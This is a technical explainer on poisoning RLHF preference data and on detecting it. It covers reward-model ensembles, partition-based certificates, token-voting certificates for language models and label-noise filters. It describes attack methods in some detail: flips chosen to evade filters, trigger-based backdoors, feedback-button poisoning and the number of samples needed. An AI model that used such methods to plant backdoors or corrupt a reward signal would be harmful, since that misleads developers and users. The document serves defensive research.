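# Detecting poisoned reward signals through reward-model disagreement and anomalies in training

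## How a poisoned comparison becomes a poisoned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score, and developers then tune the language model to score highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places most current innovation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Developers still rely on human comparisons for tone, tact and general helpfulness, which no program can check.

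Attackers can exploit that reliance because developers can verify very few of the comparisons they buy from contract annotators, download from public collections or gather from users. An attacker who corrupts a small share can teach the reward model to overrate some target content, such as a brand, an opinion, a style or a harmful behaviour, and the tuning then teaches the language model to produce it. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to detect this. One is to train several reward models on separate parts of the data and flag the comparisons or responses on which their outputs diverge, because a small batch of poison should distort some of those models more than others. The other is to watch the tuning run for gains in reward tied to a narrow kind of content.

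### From a comparison to a score

A comparison is one training item: a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response someone preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a dataset used throughout the poisoning research. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

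When the Anthropic team first looked at who had done the work, roughly twenty people had done about 80% of it. Each of them therefore supplied about 4% of the data on average, which is more than several published attacks need. The team also did not screen workers by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's, and on a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Labels that look wrong are common in such data, so a malicious one can easily go unnoticed.

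The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 people in 100 would choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by lowering the loss −log σ(preferred score − rejected score). An honest label for A adds 0.26 to the loss and pushes the two scores slightly further apart. A flipped label adds 1.46 and pushes them together more than three times as strongly (0.77 against 0.23), because it contradicts the current scores.

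This formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. Two reward models can therefore predict the same preferences and still give the same response very different raw scores. Comparing the models requires first putting their scores on a common scale.

A small number of corrupt comparisons can matter because there is little evidence about any narrow subject. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 comparisons come from an attacker and favour responses that praise a particular soft drink, while honest annotators compared responses about that drink only 20 times. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of comparisons that the attacker altered or added, is 1% overall but 96% among comparisons about the drink.

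Poisoning barely changes a reward model's accuracy on clean test comparisons, because hardly any of them contain the target content and the poisoned model ranks the rest much as a clean one would. Honest disagreement between annotators also limits that accuracy to around 70%, so a one-point drop looks like noise. When Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset in *RLHFPoison*, their reward model's accuracy at telling the safer response from the more harmful one fell from 69.92% to 68.95%.

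### From a score to a policy

The language model under training is the policy. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built around a cap: once an update has changed the probability of an output beyond a small margin, changing it further earns nothing, so a single batch has little incentive to throw the policy far off course. Developers usually also charge a price for drift, and maximise

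$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, so it cannot be relied on to keep a policy from producing content that the reward model overrates. The reward curve plots average reward over training steps.

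Best-of-N selection is a simpler procedure. The policy writes N responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses, often for several rounds. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses mention the soft drink, and the poisoned reward model always scores those highest. With N = 32, as in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), at least one of the responses to a prompt mentions the drink about 48% of the time (1 − 0.98³²), so after one round of selection, nearly half of the next training set mentions it.

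Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above, whose best solution has a known form: take the starting model's probability for a response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

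$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and drops out when one subtracts one response's score from another's. So the policy already contains a score for every response, namely how much more probable the response has become since training began. Putting this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the comparisons train the policy directly. Each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the implicit reward ranks the two the wrong way round.

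A flipped label therefore affects a DPO policy much as it affects a reward model, but DPO training leaves less evidence of the poisoning. The policy generates no responses during training, so there are none to score and no reward curve in the sense above. Experimenters still use DPO because it is stable and takes little compute, but their results may not carry over unchanged to a full pipeline with PPO.

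### Three kinds of poison, and who could plant them

The simplest attack is to flip labels, so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one and no text changes. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that an attacker might sign up as an annotator, bribe existing annotators, open fake accounts, or infect users' devices with malware that votes on their behalf. Since a preference has no correct answer, even a careful manual reader cannot tell a planted label from an eccentric one. In their most extreme case, the safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to make the reward model favour the target responses with complete success. Other domains required 1% to 10%, and in some the attack worked much less well.

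The effect of the attack depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that gives longer answers, which cost more to generate, so they began with comparisons in which the shorter response had won. The extra loss that a flip causes equals the gap between the two scores (1.2 in the example above), so they kept only comparisons in which a clean reward model scored the two responses nearly alike. Among those, they flipped the ones with the greatest difference in length. The tuned model then gave a longer answer than its clean counterpart on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when they flipped the same number of labels at random among comparisons the shorter response had won. A search for comparisons that a trained reward model strongly contradicts could miss labels chosen this way.

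An attacker who can only flip preference labels has to work with existing comparisons, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect of any one flip on the trained policy is hard to predict. An attacker who can add new comparisons can also write the responses, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did to make a model praise or disparage chosen brands and institutions. Publishers of public datasets can do this, as can anyone able to slip material into such a dataset before developers download it.

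The third kind of poison depends on a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt. Without the trigger, the trained model behaves normally. The attacker pairs the trigger with bad responses and marks them as preferred. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and appended the trigger "What do you think?" to the user's prompt. Rando and Tramèr used a secret word that elicits harmful answers of every kind. The attacker does not always need to change the text. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions that contained the word "How", and the resulting model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70% of prompts that began with "How" and on 54% of the others. If the tuning prompts lack the trigger, someone monitoring the tuning run may see nothing unusual.

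Ordinary users can do some of this with a feedback button. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote on the responses. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false ones. When 200 of 2,000 items were poisoned this way, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. With this many poisoned items, its answers to open questions about the animal did not change, although it did write a planted security flaw into 60% of its open-ended code. These results came from KTO, a training method that uses individual upvotes and downvotes. Under DPO the multiple-choice figure was 11%, which Hillel and colleagues nonetheless call comparable.

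Their experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. A hundred planted items had a significant effect on answers about fake financial news. Adding a hundred times as much clean feedback as poison still left the multiple-choice success rate at 73%, compared with 34% for a model that had seen no poison. If that holds more widely, a bigger dataset gives a developer little protection, and a poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

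### Where to look, and how to count

A developer can check for poison at three points. Before training, they can split the comparisons into non-overlapping parts, train a model on each, and flag any comparison whose label most of the models contradict or on which the models split. During tuning, they can score each new response with several reward models, or with the main reward model and a reference model trained on separately sourced, trusted data, and treat a wide gap between the scores as suspicious. Finally, they can look across the whole run for a sudden climb in the reward curve or a word that keeps appearing in high-scoring responses.

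Reward models can disagree, and rewards can climb, without poisoning. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their data, tuned a policy against the first, and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. With no attacker involved, the policy had learned to exploit the particular errors of the model it trained against. A detector at this stage therefore needs to distinguish poisoning from drift that also occurs in healthy runs.

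Three quantities describe how well a detector does. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, and it depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Take 100,000 comparisons and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which sounds respectable:

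| Poisoning rate | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.3% | 270 | 4,985 | 5% |

When 0.3% of comparisons are poisoned, as in the extreme case that Wu and colleagues report, nineteen of every twenty flagged comparisons are honest, so a flag is not enough to accuse an annotator. A developer could still discard every flagged comparison and lose only about 5% of the data, but many of the discarded labels might come from people with unusual tastes.

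For a detector that judges whole runs, the false positive rate is the share of clean runs that trigger an alarm, and clean runs take a lot of compute. If the detector raises no alarms on ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is still about one in four.

All of this concerns detection, which means identifying which items are poisoned, or at least that some are. Many studies instead measure mitigation, which means weakening the poison's effect whether or not anyone has found it. They report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted, before and after a defence. A fall in that rate is good, but it gives little information about detection. For example, discarding a random half of the comparisons also removes about half of the poison and may lower the attack success rate, even though it picks out poisoned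 comparisons no better than chance.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simplified class of policies in which the most damage that flipping a label could do depends only on how different the two responses are. Its method ranks all comparisons by that potential damage and removes the top K, or gives them less weight, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. This provably limits how far an attack within that budget can pull the training off course, but it adds some bias if the data were clean all along. Because the ranking ignores which response won, the method selects the same comparisons whether or not an attacker has flipped any labels, so the developer doesn't learn from it whether an attack took place.

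## What can be proved about models trained on separate parts of the data

If a developer trains a single reward model on every comparison, any comparison can influence everything the model does. Training several models on separate shards of the data limits that influence, because a poisoned comparison affects only the model trained on its shard. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in a proof for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and the proof carries over to comparisons with small changes.

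### One altered item, one changed vote

The procedure starts with a hash, a fixed function that turns the content of a training item into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of shards decides the item's shard. The shard must depend only on the item itself. If the developer assigned items by their position in a file, an attacker could change every model by inserting one item at the top, which would shift every later item into a different shard. The developer then trains one model per shard, fixing the order of the data and the random seed so that the same shard always produces the same model. For a new input, the procedure outputs the most common answer among the models.

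Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. Adding or removing one training item changes one shard, and therefore at most one model and one vote. The attacker does best by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k such changes the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2k, so the winner stays ahead whenever

$$n_1 - n_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The largest k that satisfies this is the vote's certificate. The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the items, so it holds even against someone who knows the dataset, the training recipe and the hash. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers prompts that contain a trigger, provided the trigger would not fool a model trained without poison.

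Replacing an item counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one item and inserts another, perhaps in a different shard. For attacks that only flip labels, Levine and Feizi avoid counting twice by assigning items to shards without using the labels. A developer with comparisons can do the same by hashing the prompt and the two responses, with the responses sorted alphabetically, and leaving out which one won. A flipped comparison then stays in its shard and counts as one change.

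If 20 reward models all prefer response A to response B, the lead is 20 and k can be at most 9, because ten altered comparisons could produce a tie. Nineteen unanimous models would also give k = 9. When checking the training data itself, the developer should leave out the model that trained on the comparison in question and use the other 19, which doesn't lower k if all 20 agree.

The best possible certificate from 20 shards covers nine comparisons, or about 0.01% of the roughly 86,000 in the first batch of HH-RLHF. In the most extreme case of Wu and colleagues, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough. In a dataset of this size, that would be 258 comparisons, nearly 29 times as many as the certificate covers.

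The certificate guarantees only that the vote matches the one the same ensemble would have produced after training on clean data, and that clean ensemble could still be wrong. It also doesn't identify the altered comparisons. If all 19 models in an ensemble disagree with a recorded label, the developer knows that nine or fewer poisoned comparisons didn't change the outcome of the vote, but the label may still come from an honest person with unusual taste. When an attacker flips comparisons between responses that a clean reward model scores nearly alike, as Wang and colleagues did, the models will probably split and the certificate will be close to zero.

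Reinforcement learning adds a further gap, because the theorem concerns votes and the policy usually trains on scores. Averaging the scores would lose the protection, since one poisoned model with an extreme output can shift the average by any amount. The median is safer if the developer first puts all the models on a common scale. With nine altered comparisons, at least 11 of the 20 models are unchanged, and the median must lie between their lowest and highest scores. This still doesn't certify the tuned policy, because small changes in reward early in a run can change how the policy develops. A guarantee for the whole run would need every reward along the way to stay the same.

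### The price of a larger certificate

Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to keep its outcome only if fewer than half of the models change, so certifying against more poisoned comparisons requires more shards, which leaves less data for each model. Certifying against a poisoning rate p in a dataset of N comparisons takes more than 2pN shards, so each shard can hold fewer than 1/(2p) comparisons, however large N is. The limit is about 167 comparisons per reward model for a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and 50 for a rate of 1%. With human labels as noisy as those in HH-RLHF, a model trained on 50 comparisons would learn little, and the vote would rarely be unanimous.

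Levine and Feizi saw this trade-off on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small labelled training photographs. With 50 shards, the individual models were 56% accurate and the ensemble 70%, and the median test image had a certificate of nine insertions or deletions. With 250 shards, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate dropped to five, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

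The certificates are much larger if the attacker is assumed to be able to change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of images, and only the labels need to be split up. With 1,000 shards of 50 labels each, the ensemble was 89% accurate and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels. Reward models already work somewhat like this, since developers usually start them from a pretrained language model. This advantage depends on the attacker having had no access to the pretraining data, and preferences are harder to learn from a few examples than image categories are.

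The trade-off may be unavoidable. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence could achieve, though that factor leaves room for practical gains.

### When the models disagree

A detector needs the models to disagree, which is a different requirement from a stable majority. Suppose a share f of the models has learned the poison and votes for the target response, while the rest vote against it. Writing the votes as 1 and 0, their average is f. The average of their squares is also f, so the variance is

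$$f - f^2 = f(1-f)$$

The variance is zero when no model has learned the poison and when all of them have, and it peaks at 0.25 when exactly half have. With 20 models, it is about 0.05 whether one has learned the poison or 19 have.

Unpoisoned comparisons also produce variance. When 14 of 20 clean models score one joke higher and six score the other higher, the variance is 0.21. The variance is only 0.13 when three of the 20 models have learned a poison and the other 17 all score the comparison the opposite way. Poison therefore stands out only where clean models would have agreed and a moderate share of the ensemble has learned the poison.

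A random split makes that middling share unlikely. Assigning comparisons to shards by hash spreads the attacker's comparisons evenly, so each shard has about the same poisoning rate as the whole dataset. If 60 poisoned comparisons fall at random into 20 shards, on average only one shard receives none. The models trained on the other shards then face similar conditions, so they will tend either all to learn the poison or all not to.

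### Splitting by annotator

Developers who record who labelled each example can keep each annotator's work in one shard. Wu and colleagues describe a public safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, where four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of the data. If every annotator labelled the same number of pairs, about 4,700, and the developer split the data randomly into 14 shards, each shard would have about 23,600 pairs, including about 1,350 from the attackers. If the developer instead gave each shard the complete work of five annotators, the attackers could reach at most four shards, leaving at least ten with no poison.

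Splitting the data by annotator instead of at random changes both the guarantee and the disagreement between models. The proof also holds when the altered item is a whole annotator, so a unanimous vote of 14 models cannot be overturned by six corrupt annotators, however many labels each supplied. If all annotators supplied equal numbers of labels, those six would account for about 28,000. With a random split into 14 shards, the guarantee would cover only six altered labels.

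Disagreement also becomes more likely. An attacker who shares a shard with four honest people supplies 20% of its labels, whereas all four attackers together supply 6% of the full dataset, so the model trained on that shard is more likely to learn the poison. If four models learn it and ten do not, the variance is 0.20. When annotators are assigned to shards at random, the four attackers land in four different shards about 68% of the time. When two or more share a shard, fewer models are affected, but at least one is trained on a higher proportion of poisoned labels.

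These figures are calculations that rest on some generous assumptions. Roughly twenty people did 80% of Anthropic's early labelling, and with a workload that uneven, some shards would be far larger than others. Annotators also have honest differences in taste, so models trained on five people each will disagree somewhat even without poisoning, which makes poisoning harder to detect. Fake accounts are a more serious problem, because one attacker with 14 of them could appear in every shard. A dataset downloaded from a public collection may not identify its annotators, in which case the developer could at best split it by source.

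Wu and colleagues recommend using many more annotators and taking a majority over several labels for each query. Both steps reduce any one annotator's influence. But even with more annotators, a coordinated group's labels will end up in every shard if the developer splits the data at random.

### Does an attack need a fixed number or a fixed share?

Splitting the training data at random helps when an attack needs a certain number of poisoned items, because each of k shards gets only about 1/k of them. It doesn't help when the attack needs a certain share of the data, because each shard has about the same poisoned share as the whole.

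Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

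Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning when they taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful questions if a trigger was present. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned items, and raising the number of clean items from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They did not train reward models or tune policies on preferences. Hillel and colleagues came closer to that in their experiments with a feedback button, which also suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the data.

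The fine-tuning experiments show that irrelevant clean data do not dilute a triggered attack, but they do not show what happens when honest data directly contradict the poison. Every dataset contained equal numbers of harmful questions with refusals and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. The data that grew a hundredfold were ordinary instructions, which give a model no reason to refuse or comply.

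That distinction probably matters for preferences. The attacker who wants praise for a soft drink rewarded has to outweigh honest comparisons of other soft drinks, or of advertising in general, which counteract the poisoned ones. A larger dataset contains more of these honest comparisons, so the attacker may need to poison a fixed share of the relevant data. A secret trigger appears in no honest comparison, so a fixed number of poisoned comparisons may be enough.

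Suppose the threshold is 250 items for any model, and the attacker plants 258 in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on everything learns the poison. Each of 20 random shards receives about 13 poisoned comparisons, so no shard model learns it. The shard models agree with one another but differ from the full model, which a developer who trained both could notice. To control the ensemble's majority vote, the attacker would need about 5,000 comparisons, or 2,750 if they knew the hash and could word their responses to land in 11 chosen shards.

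If the threshold is instead 0.3% of a model's training data, the full model and all 20 shard models learn the poison, so they don't disagree. Since this hasn't been measured directly for reward models, a developer can't assume that a random-shard ensemble is clean just because its models agree.

A larger dataset helps against a fixed number of poisoned items but not against a fixed share. A formal certificate against 250 poisoned items needs 501 shards, which leaves about 172 comparisons per model in a dataset of 86,000 and about 2,000 in a dataset of a million. If the attacker instead poisons a fixed share p of the data, each shard is limited to 1/(2p) comparisons, whatever the size of the dataset.

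### Certificates for language models

The majority vote was designed for a classifier that chooses from a short list of answers. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an attacker who changes one token may change all the later ones too. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, train one policy per shard and have the policies vote on each token. They certify two properties separately. A reply is stable if the attacker cannot change it, and valid if the attacker cannot turn it into a particular harmful reply.

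Suppose 20 policies vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request: nine choose "Sorry", eight choose "I" and three choose "Sure". One altered training item could move a vote from "Sorry" to "I" and change the winner, so the stability certificate is zero. But that change would be harmless, and making "Sure" win is much harder. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the fewest altered items needed to do it. The attacker repeatedly moves a vote to "Sure" from whichever other word is leading. After four moves, "Sure" ties with "I" at seven votes each, and after five it leads with eight votes against six and six. An attacker with three altered items therefore cannot produce the dangerous opening.

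They also used a voting rule that Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, developed for image classifiers. In the first round, each model votes as usual. In the second, every model chooses between the two leaders using the scores it gave them, so models that first voted for other options still affect the result. If the three models that voted "Sure" score "Sorry" above "I", the lead grows from 9–8 to 12–8 and survives one altered item. An attacker might also try to eliminate the eventual winner in the first round, so the final certificate is the smaller of the certificates for the two rounds.

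Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 shards and tuned three small language models on each with DPO. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which no attacker with k altered items could change the first token:

| Model and voting rule | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B, majority | 94.6 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 62.0 |
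| Gemma2-2B, majority | 86.3 | 66.2 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, majority | 91.8 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 53.9 |

With the majority rule and 20 shards, k = 9 requires a unanimous vote, which the Gemma policies reached on fewer than one prompt in ten. The guarantee also covers only a short opening of the reply. For the OLMo policies under majority voting, the certified opening averaged 6.1 tokens at k = 1 and half a token at k = 9. Validity holds up better as k increases. At k = 5, the attacker could not induce the chosen harmful first token on 96% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model, but at k = 9 that fell to between 26% and 55%.

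Part of this agreement may have little to do with preferences. All 20 policies start from the same pretrained model and train for only 250 steps each, so they share its tendencies. Ghitu and Wicker found that certificates sometimes grew stronger later in a reply, and traced this to policies collapsing into stock refusals, which gets worse when each shard has little data. The guarantee also covers only the preference data. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining text, all 20 policies would inherit the poisoned behavior and vote for it.

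Their largest experiment tested software agents that choose which external tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. The theoretical maximum is 250, so the 500 models must have voted nearly unanimously on that request.

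The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate can be as strong for a wrong call as for a right one. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Enough parallel hardware would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of their computation and made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

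These models are policies tuned with DPO and tool callers trained on examples, not reward models. Ghitu and Wicker also tested the DPO ensembles against real attacks, but the results bear more on mitigation than on proof. The underlying theorem would apply directly to reward models, and using 500 of them would be more practical in one respect, because they would run during training and not each time a user sends a request. But a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so two of the refinements above add nothing. A run-off has no votes for minor candidates to redistribute, and any change to the verdict produces the attacker's target.

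### Counting the flips each model can absorb

All the certificates so far assume that one altered item completely controls the model trained on its shard, which is very pessimistic for a reward model trained on 4,300 comparisons. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) drops this assumption for label flips. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each model's shard to change that model's vote to a given answer. It then finds the combination of models that would let the attacker change the ensemble's answer with the fewest flips.

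With only two verdicts, the last step is simply to sort the models by how many flips each can absorb, then add up the flips needed to change each verdict, starting with the most fragile model, until the majority breaks. If each of 20 unanimous reward models could absorb 25 flips without changing its verdict, an attacker would need 26 flips in each of ten shards to force a tie, so the certificate would be 259 flips instead of nine. That would cover 0.3% of the 86,000 comparisons in the first batch of HH-RLHF, with 4,300 comparisons to train each model.

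On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with ten shards certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median image than the older method did with 1,000 shards. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that splitting the data very finely isn't always necessary. If the same held for reward models, a developer could keep shards large enough to train a useful model on each.

The difficulty is calculating how many labels can be flipped without changing a model's prediction. Their exact method applies to infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler technique that compares each new input with the training examples. For networks of ordinary width, they use an existing method that tracks how far poisoned labels could move the parameters, and they note that its bounds can become useless after a few training steps. Neither method extends to a reward model fine-tuned from a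 language model with billions of parameters. A reward model that trains only a final layer on top of fixed features would be more promising.

### Attackers who react while training continues

Partition guarantees assume that each altered item affects only one shard. This assumption can fail when a developer repeatedly tunes a policy, collects new comparisons of its responses and trains again. A poisoned comparison in the first round can change the policy, so honest annotators judge different responses in the second. The effects can then reach every shard through comparisons that the attacker never touched. The attacker can also watch how the model changes and adjust the next batch of poison.

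Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive a guarantee against an attacker who adapts during training, without splitting the data. Their learner receives one item at a time and updates its parameters θ. Each item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε, and the attacker can see the parameters and choose any item within an allowed range. The guarantee limits the long-run average of the attacker's gain ℓ(θ), which could be the learner's error on some target topic.

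The proof uses an auxiliary function λ(θ), which the defender is free to choose. Once the process has settled into a steady state, λ rises as often as it falls, so its average change per step is zero. Adding that change to the attacker's gain therefore leaves the long-run average as it was, and no average can exceed the largest single value:

$$\text{average gain} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\, z}\Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \Big)$$

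Here z is the attacker's item and θ′ the parameter after the update. A good choice of λ makes the limit tight. Suppose the learner estimates an average by moving its estimate a small fraction η of the way toward each new item. Honest items average zero, the attacker may submit values up to 10, and ε is 1%. The attacker wants the estimate as high as possible, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the terms that contain θ cancel, leaving the expected value of the next item, which is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The estimate therefore can't average more than 0.1 in the long run, however the attacker times the poison.

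Bose and colleagues work out such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes, and use them to decide how much regularisation or random noise to add during training. A reward model that is linear in fixed features has the same form as these classifiers, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns each comparison into a two-way classification of the difference between the responses' features. The limit applies to average damage, so unlike a vote certificate it can't guarantee any single judgment. Bose and colleagues leave more complex learners, which would include a fine-tuned language model, to future work.

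## Controlled experiments that flag suspicious comparisons

A vote certificate limits the effect of a few altered comparisons, but it doesn't identify which ones to remove. Researchers have tried to find them by looking for labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. They usually test these filters by planting wrong labels in an ordinary dataset, mostly at random and at rates of 10% to 40%. A real attacker chooses which labels to corrupt and may need far fewer. The filters have done much worse against wrong labels chosen this way.

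### Checking each label with models that never saw it

To screen labels with an ensemble, a developer scores each comparison only with the reward models that did not train on it. For each model, the developer subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, so a positive difference means that the model agrees with the label. Some reward models produce larger differences than others, so the developer divides each difference by the typical size for that model. The mean and the spread (standard deviation) across models then summarise the verdict. Three comparisons might come out like this:

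| Comparison | Differences from five models | Mean | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −1.0, −1.3, −0.8, −1.2, −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.5, −0.9, 0.4, −1.1, 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The developer keeps comparison A. All five models contradict B's label, so the developer drops that comparison or reverses its label. The models split on C, so the developer gives it less weight or trains towards a softer target, such as a 60% chance that the preferred response is better.

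Checking a label with models that weren't trained on it matters because a large model can memorise its training data. When Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network on comparisons built from Amazon product ratings, it reached 100% accuracy on its training labels and 92.3% on test labels. If a model fits every training label, its final scores agree with the wrong labels too, so they can't reveal which ones are wrong.

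Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, credit *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) with proposing to filter comparisons by how consistently several reward models judge them. They also cite the 2024 paper's estimate that 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Ordinary mistakes and differences of taste are enough to explain this noise, which was already in the public data.

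Deliberate poison is harder to screen out this way because the planted comparisons reinforce one another. Suppose an attacker flips 258 of 86,000 labels, all in favour of the same target content, and the developer holds out a tenth of the data at a time. The model that checks a flipped label has then trained on about 232 of the others. If those are enough to teach it the poisoned preference, its prediction will match the flipped label, which won't be flagged. Training each model on only a tenth of the data would leave it with about 26 flipped labels, which helps if the attack needs a fixed number of them but not if it needs a fixed share of the data.

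### Two reward models that choose each other's data

Collaborative Reward Modeling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains two reward models side by side on the same batches of comparisons instead of training a large ensemble. Each model ranks the batch by how strongly its own scores support the recorded labels, then passes the top share to the other model as training data. With an assumed noise rate of 20%, each model discards the lowest-ranked 20% of the batch. The method also presents the comparisons in order of difficulty, starting with those where the score gap is largest.

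The exchange is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. A model that selects its own training data tends to keep labels that match its own predictions, including wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a version in which each model filtered its own data did worse than the two-model version.

They planted bad labels by reversing 20% or 40% of the training labels at random. The table gives the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF, both on HH-RLHF's own test set and on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons:

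| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF, standard | HH-RLHF, two models | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.1 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 74.4 |

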